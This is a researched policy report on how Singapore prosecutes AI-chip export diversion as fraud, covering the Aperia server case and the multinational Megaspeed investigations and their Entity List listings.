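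Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan defended this position in the same debate. He argued that about 200 countries could each issue their own export rules, and that Singapore cannot be bound to enforce them all. He added that a small state has to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025).

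The government nevertheless expects companies in Singapore to take into account foreign controls that apply to their business, and it promises to investigate any company that uses deception to evade them. The Ministry of Home Affairs repeated both points almost unchanged in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police therefore have no grounds to investigate an honest sale that breaks only American law. Singapore Customs helps foreign agencies with their inquiries only as far as Singapore law permits.

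In April 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the safeguards against diversion were sufficient. Trade Minister Gan Kim Yong replied that customs officers select cargo for inspection according to risk, to avoid unnecessary delays at the port. He again linked any action to "fraudulent or dishonest practices", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on Safeguards to prevent diversion of restricted goods* (2025).

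Prosecuting fraud lets Singapore punish much of the conduct that worries the United States, because it is hard to buy restricted servers for a forbidden customer without lying. American rules push suppliers to ask who the end user is, and a buyer who answers truthfully will probably not get the servers. Singapore can still accurately tell China that it is only punishing fraud.

### What prosecutors have to prove

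The offense, section 424B of the Penal Code, covers fraud connected to contracts for goods or services. It took effect on July 28, 2023, a few months before the earliest alleged lie, so prosecutors could not have used it for purchases before that date. Parliament wrote it with the Libor scandal in mind. In that scandal, bankers submitted false figures for a benchmark interest rate, and British prosecutors struggled to show which victims had relied on them. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove that anyone was deceived, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explains.

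In the Aperia case, prosecutors must first show that someone made a representation, such as an order form or an email naming the end user. A representation can be implied and can concern a person's intentions as well as facts. It must also be false, which the statute defines as untrue or misleading, and the person making it must know that it is or might be. LawPlayer's *Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position* reproduces this definition.

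Finally, the accused must have acted "fraudulently or dishonestly". A person acts fraudulently if they intend to deceive someone and thereby gain an advantage or cause a detriment. A person acts dishonestly if they intend a wrongful gain or loss, or if they know that reasonable and honest people would consider what they are doing dishonest. Both definitions date from a 2019 reform of the code, published on Singapore Statutes Online. The Aperia executives are charged with conspiracy, so prosecutors must also prove that they acted together.

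Prosecutors do not have to prove that the false statement was material, meaning important to the supplier's decision. Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) explains that requiring materiality would have shifted attention back to the victim. Prosecutors therefore do not need a Dell manager to testify that Dell would have refused the order. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, gave a stricter definition than the statute's in March 2025, when he told reporters that fraud means inducing someone to do what they otherwise would not have done.

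Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both for each charge. Companies face a fine with no stated upper limit.

Under section 424B, prosecutors have to show what the buyer intended when it placed the order. A broken promise is not enough for a conviction, because the section does not cover honest business mistakes or contract disputes. Suppose a company buys 50 servers from Dell and says it will use them, then loses its main client and sells them six months later. It may have broken its contract, but it did not lie when it placed the order.

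### Why the final destination still matters

Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that investigators did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). None of the charges is for sending the servers to Malaysia or China. The destination still matters because it helps show whether the buyer's statement was false and whether the buyer knew it.

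If a company told Dell that it would be the end user, and the server was running in another company's data center in Johor three weeks later, the company probably never meant to keep it. Where the servers ended up also helps explain why the buyers might have lied. During most of the period in the charges, a Malaysian data center without a Chinese parent could generally buy advanced chips without an American license. If the servers stayed with such a customer, the buyers had little obvious reason to hide its name, except perhaps to protect their margin as middlemen. If the servers went to China, the buyers had a clear reason to lie, because the supplier could not lawfully have sold them to the real customer.

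Prosecutors may not need to trace the servers' whole route. In November 2026 they alleged that one Aperia company had sold 917 servers to two other companies. A company that resells a server is not its end user in the ordinary sense of the term. If invoices and bank records in Singapore prove the sales, and their timing shows that Aperia planned them from the start, a court could convict without learning whether any of the servers reached China. This may be why the case has advanced even though no official has publicly established where the servers ended up.

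The defense could try to exploit the vagueness of "end user" when a buyer rents its servers out. The charges against one defendant, Li Ming, no longer seem to depend on the term. In March 2025 Li was accused of naming his company as the end user. By July 2026 police described the false statement as a claim that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. A court can check that claim without defining "end user". The charges against the Aperia executives still rely on the term.

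### From the raids to the fifth defendant

The inquiry began with an anonymous tip, which Shanmugam said had not come from any government. He also said the United States had made no request in the matter. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Police were also investigating 22 individuals and companies.

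Prosecutors charged three of the nine the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of the Aperia group, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales, according to police. Both faced a charge of conspiring to defraud a server supplier. Li Ming, a Chinese national who police say controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life, faced an individual charge of defrauding a supplier.

*New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reports that on March 6 prosecutors named Dell as the supplier in the first charge against Wei and Woon and added a second charge concerning Supermicro. The second charge alleges a false assurance that the goods would go only to the authorized recipients. Prosecutors charged Li with gaining improper access to a bank account. Investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and were seeking help from law enforcement agencies abroad.

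A week later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million. They believed Wei had paid himself dividends of tens of millions of dollars and Woon had received a bonus of millions, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore prosecutors say US servers fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer asked for proof of the value. The police announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not repeat the US$390 million figure, so it rests on what prosecutors said in court. It is the value of the transactions under suspicion, not the profit or the value of chips known to have reached China.

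More than a year passed before prosecutors charged anyone else. On April 2, 2026, they accused Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, of conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) dates the alleged lies from November 2023 to February 2025. Press reports in 2025 had placed Wei's and Woon's alleged offenses only in 2024.

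In July 2026, prosecutors expanded the case by adding Asus as a third allegedly deceived supplier, charging four companies and bringing the first money-laundering charges. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Lim and Woon each allegedly received about S$1.2 million (a Singapore dollar was then worth a little under 80 US cents) in their personal accounts, of which about S$1 million came from crime. Wei allegedly received S$5.8 million in personal accounts, including S$3.2 million from crime. Wei also allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth S$55 million, which is consistent with the dividends that prosecutors had described in court the year before.

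Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and issued an order that bars anyone from disposing of the house. News reports that they seized S$56 million in assets are therefore slightly wrong.

Police wrote on July 1 that one of the four companies, Luxuriate Your Life, already faced two charges. The three Aperia companies were charged on July 6. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported that Wei received nine more charges at that hearing, for a total of 11, which matches the police count of eight fraud charges and three for money laundering.

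Wei pleaded not guilty, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026). Hess described the case as one about rerouting servers to China, but the police announcements do not allege this. Wei's lawyers said that the Aperia companies would also contest every charge. They asked for "the regulatory flux" to be taken into account, since the transactions had involved suppliers and customers in several jurisdictions. That argument would be stronger against a charge of breaking American export rules, which changed repeatedly in those years, because the rules do not affect whether a statement about who will use a server is false. Confusion about the rules could still help the defense argue that the executives were not dishonest, if they believed that the supplier's form was a formality.

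AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that the fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges in November. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, which suggests one charge for each transaction. Police said Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

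Press accounts disagree about the date of the charges and the offense. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, gave November 12, while AsiaOne gave Friday, November 13, the day police commented on the charges. The later date seems more likely. AsiaOne's opening lines describe the charges as consenting to fraud, whereas CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. The penalty AsiaOne reported supports CNA's description, because ten years in prison and a S$500,000 fine per charge is the maximum for money laundering, while the maximum prison term for fraud is 20 years.

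| Defendant | Role | Charges by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 1 fraudulent trading, 1 computer misuse, 1 abetting a director's neglect of duty |
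| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 money laundering |
| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 fraud |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Alleged buyers of 917 servers from Aperia International | Apparently money laundering |

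The 917 servers are the first public indication of the case's physical scale. Nobody has said how many chips they held, but if each had eight H100s, the total would be about 7,300, or roughly 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the values Malaysian customs put on the servers it seized in 2026, the 917 servers would be worth between $165 million and $375 million. They could therefore account for a large part of the US$390 million, although prosecutors have not publicly connected the two figures.

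The case remains at an early stage, and prosecutors were still adding defendants twenty-one months after the raids. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the three Aperia companies for August 14, 2026. As of July, Li had not indicated a plea, according to The Edge Singapore. Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case* notes that reports conflict on whether Wei was free on bail or in custody after the July hearing.

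### Where Nvidia bills and where it delivers

Singapore's ministers quantified the gap between Nvidia's billings and deliveries in the country, which had worried American lawmakers. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), customers billed in Singapore provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, but goods physically shipped there accounted for less than 1%. At least 21 of every 22 dollars billed in Singapore were for goods delivered elsewhere. In November 2026, newspapers were still quoting the 22% as if it came from Nvidia's latest results.

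Jamus Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, noted that Singapore had accounted for around a fifth of Nvidia's $91 billion in revenue over nine months, more than China and Hong Kong combined. Lim thought the explanation was legitimate accounting, but warned that such a large imbalance would invite action from abroad. Balakrishnan replied that this was not unusual for a country whose trade is three times its economic output. Nvidia had told the government that many of its customers bought chips through their Singapore entities for products bound for the United States and other Western countries, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025).

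The figure of less than 1% covers products that Nvidia itself sold to Singapore, which Tan See Leng said went mainly to large enterprises and the government. Aperia allegedly bought finished servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Nvidia would probably have recorded the chips in those servers as sales to the manufacturers, so thousands of chips could pass through Singapore in other companies' servers without affecting the figure.

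The fraud offense suits Singapore because the country handles so much of the paperwork. If a Singapore company orders servers from Taiwan for direct delivery to Johor, Singapore's customs officers can't inspect them. But the company still declares the end user from an office in Singapore, where police can seize the company's computers and trace the payments.

### What a fraud charge can and cannot reach

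Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that Singapore already had the laws it needed and that the issue was enforcement. The Aperia case partly supports this. Prosecutors charged the first three men within a day of the raids, without waiting for a new law or a decision on which chips to control. The maximum prison sentence for fraud is twice that for shipping AI chips without a Malaysian permit. The laundering charges also put the profits at risk, and losing those may deter a middleman more than losing a shipment.

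The charges against Shi could extend the method to buyers further down the chain. Prosecutors are treating the servers themselves as the proceeds of fraud, so a later buyer may be guilty without having spoken to Dell or Supermicro. If the court agrees, anyone in Singapore who buys a large batch of AI servers secondhand will have good reason to ask how the seller got them. But if prosecutors cannot prove that Aperia lied to its suppliers, they will struggle to show that the servers were criminal proceeds.

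Singapore can't easily use fraud charges when nobody lies. If a supplier never asks about the end user, the buyer gives no false answer, and staying silent is an offense under section 424B only if the buyer had a legal duty to disclose. Singapore is in effect punishing false answers to questions that suppliers ask largely because of American law. It would have little left to prosecute if the United States dropped its controls or suppliers stopped asking.

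Fraud is harder to prove when the supplier knows the truth. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the supplier was deceived, but they must prove a fraudulent or dishonest state of mind, and a buyer can hardly intend to deceive a seller who knows about the scheme. If one corrupt salesperson helped mislead the rest of the company, prosecutors could still bring a fraud case and perhaps charge the salesperson as a conspirator. If the company's management knowingly sold to a front company, the false form might deceive nobody, and the main offense would be under American law. This possibility is realistic, since the US has indicted Supermicro employees who allegedly supplied a front company themselves. In the Aperia case, prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or any of the three suppliers of wrongdoing.

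Another weakness is the difficulty of getting evidence from abroad. "We only know what we know in Singapore," said Shanmugam, who had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. Suppliers' internal records may be in America, and proof of where the servers went is in Malaysia or beyond. Local invoices and bank statements may be enough for the Aperia prosecution, but in the separate Megaspeed inquiry, police cited limited information from abroad when they found insufficient evidence against a former director (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*).

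Fraud charges also come late. Long prison sentences may discourage other middlemen, but they will not recover the computing power. The alleged lies to suppliers continued for about 15 months, until the month of the raids, and the inquiry began only after an anonymous tip. Customs officers could have stopped the servers when they entered or left Singapore, but apparently had no reason to. Shanmugam said that declarations to government agencies about the final destination might also have been false, and customs officials opened their own inquiry under the laws on imports and exports. None of the charges that police have announced comes from that inquiry. Police have frozen a house and money in bank accounts, but have not reported recovering any servers.

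Fraud prosecution is weakest against a customer who only rents servers. Suppose a Singapore company tells Dell that it will install 500 servers in a local data center and lease them to other companies, and it leases them to a developer in Beijing. The company's statement was true, and the developer made no statement to Dell. Section 424B covers contracts for services, so police might have a case if the developer lied to the data center about its identity. If it gave its real name and paid its bills, it could train a model in Singapore without defrauding anyone.

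## The Megaspeed investigations in four countries

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out computing power on Nvidia servers and has affiliates in neighboring countries. By November 2026, authorities in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia were looking into whether servers linked to the company had gone on to China. None had announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

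The case became prominent that month because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on November 12 after reports of an affair with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, and was returning to the post by November 24. Some US officials suspect her of passing information to Beijing, which rejects the allegation that she is a spy. With the press asking questions, governments that rarely comment on open investigations published dated accounts of what they had done.

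### What Megaspeed does and where its servers went

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said she was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, but did not name the others. Ownership matters because the 2023 US license requirement would have applied to Megaspeed if it had a Chinese parent.

Megaspeed reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Some of the money may have come from customers, since Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing power rentals. US rules at the time generally allowed rentals to Chinese customers, so large purchases and Chinese revenue are as consistent with an ordinary rental business as with smuggling.

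The difference is whether the servers are still in the data centers. The main public evidence is that, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's inspectors left about 50,000 imported chips uncataloged. Smuggling could explain this, but the chips could also be in storage or at a site the inspectors did not visit.

Singapore's police have said that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The ministry did not specify whether Megaspeed placed the orders itself or relied on other buyers.

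In Malaysia, Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix has an office in Johor and rents space in data centers. The Indonesian subsidiary works out of another company's office in South Jakarta. An employee there said the subsidiary also rents space on an industrial estate in Cikarang, about 45 kilometers east of the capital (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*).

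### How the American and Singaporean inquiries met

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account on November 12, 2026. The US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement four days later (Department of Justice, 2026).

| Date | US departments' account | Singapore's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring turns up suspicious activity | Singapore does not yet know of any US interest in Megaspeed |
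| February 2025 | No entry | Police and customs open their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | No entry |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents, with Singaporean officers, carry out an end-use check and interview Huang | On June 24, BIS carries out a voluntary check. Police interview Huang the same day and impound her passport |
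| July 7, 2025 | No entry | Police and prosecutors ask US officials for help with Supermicro |
| From September 2025 | Justice leads the criminal investigation, from an unstated date after the June check | Police repeat the request several times to Justice and the FBI |
| February 2026 | No entry | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang, warn her and bar her from returning |
| November 2026 | The investigation continues | The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues |

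For about four months, Singapore and the United States were both investigating Megaspeed, and Singapore says it did not know about the American inquiry. US officials had an early chance to mention it, because Singapore had asked Washington for information about the wider server case by March 2025. They may have feared a leak, or they may not have known that Singapore was looking at Megaspeed.

The two governments also describe the June 24 check differently. The American departments call it an "enforcement action" that BIS agents took with Singaporean law enforcement. The Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification by BIS, and presents the police interview as part of Singapore's separate inquiry. The accounts can be reconciled, because BIS has no power to enter premises in Singapore and needed the company's agreement, while the police could use their own powers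 to take Huang's passport. If Singaporean officers did accompany the Americans, they must have known about the visit at least shortly beforehand.

Neither government has published what the check found. It apparently took place at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, but the servers that interested the police had gone to Malaysia. The agents could read documents and question the chief executive but could hardly have counted the servers.

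### Why Singapore let Huang leave

Police impounded Huang's passport under Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code because she did not live in the country and might not have come back for questioning. They kept it for eight months, during which Singapore could require her to attend interviews, a power the United States lacked while she was there. Neither government's statement mentions a US request for her extradition, which would normally have required US charges against her.

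In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses relating to the possible inaccurate declarations. This conclusion does not cover Megaspeed or anyone else, nor does it cover the suspicion of spying, which Singapore did not investigate.

The police did conclude that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, which in Singapore replaces prosecution and is not a conviction, and barred her from re-entering the country. She got her passport back on February 26 and left the same day. The Ministry of Home Affairs said Singapore had handled other cases similarly.

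Prosecutors could perhaps have charged her with lying to the police and kept her in Singapore longer. But after eight months, it would have been hard to defend using a lesser charge to hold someone they could not connect to the main offense. The re-entry ban has a drawback too, because the police can no longer simply call her in if new evidence emerges.

Police have the same problem with the six other people under investigation, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. In the Aperia case, by contrast, police could arrest suspects on the day of the raids. In the Megaspeed case, they can examine the company's local records and bank accounts, but anyone they decide to charge will probably have to be brought from abroad.

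### The dispute over Supermicro's records

Singapore says it lacked evidence partly because Supermicro, which supplied servers relevant to the inquiry, gave only limited cooperation. On July 7, 2025, police and prosecutors asked American officials to help get the company to cooperate, and from September they repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that by November 2026 they had still received little information about Supermicro or help with it.

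These records are important because Singapore's fraud offense requires prosecutors to prove what a buyer told its supplier. The police may find an order form or email at the buyer's office in Singapore, but if the buyer has deleted it, the supplier may have the only remaining copy.

Supermicro disputes this account. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company said Megaspeed was "never" its customer and rejected the claim that its cooperation had been limited. The first statement does not necessarily contradict Singapore's account. If other companies bought the servers and passed them to Megaspeed, Supermicro's order books would list only those companies. The records would still show what the buyers had declared, but they might not have been enough to charge Huang, because prosecutors would also have had to connect her to another company's false statement.

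The American departments did not mention Singapore's requests in their joint statement. When Garekar asked about them, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement that it had arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others in the $2.5 billion smuggling case.

That answer may be part of the explanation. While Singapore was asking for help, US prosecutors were preparing a case against people at Supermicro, and they had good reason not to share evidence before the arrests. This would explain the months up to March 2026 but not the eight months after. It also fits poorly with what Singapore says it wanted, which included US pressure on the company to cooperate as well as information from US files.

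Whether Singapore's requests were formal may also matter. US courts can order a company to produce records for a foreign criminal investigation if the foreign government formally requests legal assistance, but an informal request depends on voluntary cooperation. The ministry described a meeting and several reminders but did not say whether Singapore had also used the formal procedure.

On the evidence so far, Singapore probably asked the United States for help repeatedly and got little. It gave a date for its first request and named the agencies that received the later ones. The US departments did not dispute any of this, although they said they were publishing their own account partly to correct inaccurate reports. Singapore had an interest in publicizing the complaint, because by November 2026 it had to explain why it had let Huang go, and a lack of American help was a convenient reason.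 Nobody outside the two governments can judge whether the missing records would have changed the outcome.

Diplomats have since tried to calm the dispute. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, discussed the case with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau during a visit to Washington on November 12 and 13. On November 16 Teo said the two countries had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). After the meeting, neither government disclosed next steps or said whether Singapore would get the records.

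### Whether the American inquiry stalled

Journalists have also questioned how hard the US government pursued the case. On November 9, 2026, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department. According to a summary of the report by the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, this happened after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said that senior Commerce officials had approved the contact. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered.

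Another Taiwanese journalist, 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, dated the contact to August 2025 and read the joint statement as a denial that the inquiry had been interrupted. But the departments complained of inaccurate reports without identifying any, and said only that Justice took the lead some time after the June check. Their chronology does not rule out a pause in August 2025.

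By Singapore's account, its police began sending requests about Supermicro to Justice and the FBI in September 2025, so Justice had probably taken over the case by then. If the handover was as disorderly as the press reports suggest, the timing of the requests might explain some of the silence without any deliberate refusal.

### Speedmatrix and the Malaysian site visits

On November 13, 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Its officials had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but MITI said these visits were routine industry monitoring and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) noted that the ministry did not specify what the companies might have been cleared of. The ministry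 and customs were still reviewing Speedmatrix's imports.

Speedmatrix brings its own servers and chips into the country, according to MITI. The company therefore knows the most about where each server is. The data center's owner supplies the space, electricity and cooling, and may have no record of the equipment behind a tenant's locked door.

An official inspecting such a facility can count the servers, but needs serial numbers from the manufacturer to confirm that these are the servers the company imported. Supermicro's records could therefore help Malaysia as well as Singapore.

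Electricity bills would be another good test. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's gap would need roughly 60 megawatts if they were all H100s running at full load. That is as much as a large data center uses, and a landlord who meters tenants would have noticed it. Low consumption would not prove that the chips had left the country, since they might be idle, but Speedmatrix would then have to explain why it had bought such expensive equipment and not used it.

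The dates complicate any Malaysian prosecution. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Malaysia began requiring permits for outgoing AI chips on July 14, so many of the servers had probably arrived before the requirement took effect. If Speedmatrix sent some of them abroad before that date, prosecutors could not rely on the permit requirement for those shipments. Later shipments are simpler to investigate, because MITI can check whether the company notified it or applied for a permit.

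### The reported search in Jakarta

Indonesian police searched the Jakarta office of Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request, a senior Indonesian official told Soeriaatmadja on condition of anonymity. Officers reportedly found server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked, but no Nvidia chips. The official said most of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed companies had bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

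The national police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, contradicted the story's main claim the day after it appeared. *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed* (Yunizar, 2026) reports that he confirmed an FBI request but said no search had taken place yet. He also said the police's criminal investigation department was looking into the matter.

Another article from the same day, *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026), reported that the coordinating minister for politics and security, Dudung Abdurachman, had acknowledged a search. But it quoted him as saying only that the authorities were examining the allegation and could not yet prove it, which does not confirm the search.

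The FBI's request and an Indonesian police inquiry are on the record, but the only source for the search is an unnamed official. Officers may have made an informal visit that the police chief does not count as a search, or the official may have been wrong.

If the search happened, its significance depends on where it took place. The official mentioned the subsidiary's office, but Soeriaatmadja also asked the police about a search at the industrial estate in Cikarang and got no answer. It would be unremarkable for an office to have no AI chips, but unused racks in rented data center space would be more suspicious, because they would suggest that Megaspeed had prepared a site, or made it look as if it had, and never installed the servers.

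The private jet story is plausible for a few small, urgent consignments but doubtful for large quantities. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50,000 chips would weigh around 800 tonnes in their servers. A large business jet can carry perhaps three tonnes, so moving them would take more than 250 flights. Smugglers could save a lot of weight by removing the chips from the servers, but a cargo flight or a falsely labelled shipping container would still be more practical.

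The official says most of the hardware went to Indonesia, but Singapore says the servers in its inquiry went to Malaysia, and MITI says Speedmatrix brings in servers for its own operations there. All three could be right if the servers stopped in Malaysia before going on to Indonesia. In that case, Malaysian customs should have export records for them, or false declarations to investigate. None of the governments has published evidence linking the shipments to Malaysia with those to Indonesia.

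### Seven companies on the Entity List

On November 23, 2026, the US government filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the names as they appear there:

| Country in the rule | Companies |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International |
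| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

Suppliers now need a license to send these companies any item covered by US export regulations, including ordinary spare parts, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing equipment to unauthorized users or uses. The rule contains no finding that diversion occurred.

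A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides whether to list a company. It can act on reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a risk, which is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and it doesn't have to give prior notice or invite public comment. The government could therefore list Megaspeed while the Justice Department was still deciding whether it had a case, and the listing is weak evidence of guilt.

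The rule lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and Soeriaatmadja describes Megaspeed's PT as an Indonesian company with an address in Jakarta. The rule therefore lists no company under Indonesia, even though an Indonesian official had said a week earlier that most of the hardware probably went there. PT Megaspeed International may have a Malaysian address, or the heading may be a mistake.

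Apex may have little to do with the other six companies. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) describes all the companies as related to Megaspeed, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights. The rule names no parent company. If Apex does belong to Alibaba, it already needed a license for advanced chips under the 2023 rules on companies with a Chinese parent, so the main change is that it now needs one for other American goods too.

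Megaspeed has called its business "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has also hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. On November 15, before the listing, the company said that Huang had left on August 30, 2025, and no longer had any role there. Singapore's police still held her passport when she left the company, and her departure does not change what happened to servers that Megaspeed obtained under her management.

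The listing came 17 months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. 吳 noted that the Financial Times had reported that Commerce was delaying the listing. Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia, so until the listing, a server maker or reseller without a Chinese link could still have supplied Megaspeed. The Entity List blocks such sales by suppliers who obey US law. In the same month as the listing, the United States also introduced a wider licensing rule for AI chips in the region.

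Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, did not publicly object to the listing. He said on November 24 that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls, and that talks with US authorities were continuing. The listing does not oblige Singapore or Malaysia to seize anything. The servers Speedmatrix already has in Johor can keep running for its customers until they need American parts. Malaysian officials still have to find out how many servers are there.

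## Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam

One of the Megaspeed companies that Washington put on its Entity List is in Thailand, but the largest alleged diversion linked to Thailand involves a different company. US prosecutors say an unnamed Southeast Asian firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers for a scheme that sent huge quantities of them to China, and Bloomberg has identified the firm as a Bangkok company. No Thai seizure, charge or criminal investigation over AI chips is publicly known. In mid-2026, Thailand's law on sensitive exports did not yet require a license for the chips. Indonesia had even less relevant law when these cases began, and Vietnam adopted a strategic trade decree only in October 2025.

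### US prosecutions with a Thai connection

In November 2025, US authorities arrested four people living in the United States and accused them of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought the chips through a Florida company that presented itself as a real estate business but never dealt in property. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they allegedly exported 400 A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Law enforcement stopped two later exports of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The department did not specify which chips went through which country, so Thailand's share is unknown.

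Prosecutors in Georgia charged three other men in March 2026 over a plan to present Thai companies as the buyers of servers. In October 2023, one of the men ordered 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer for about $170 million and certified that they were not going to China. Naming a Thai buyer was useful because 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a US license for sale to China, while US rules generally allowed sales of advanced chips to Thailand without one.

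The plan failed before anything was shipped, so Thai customs officers had no chance to intervene. The manufacturer noticed that one of the men ran a company based in China, and that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chip's designer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. An April 2024 order for another 500 servers, in the name of a second Thai company, also fell through, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*. The department did not say whether the Thai companies knew how the men were using their names.

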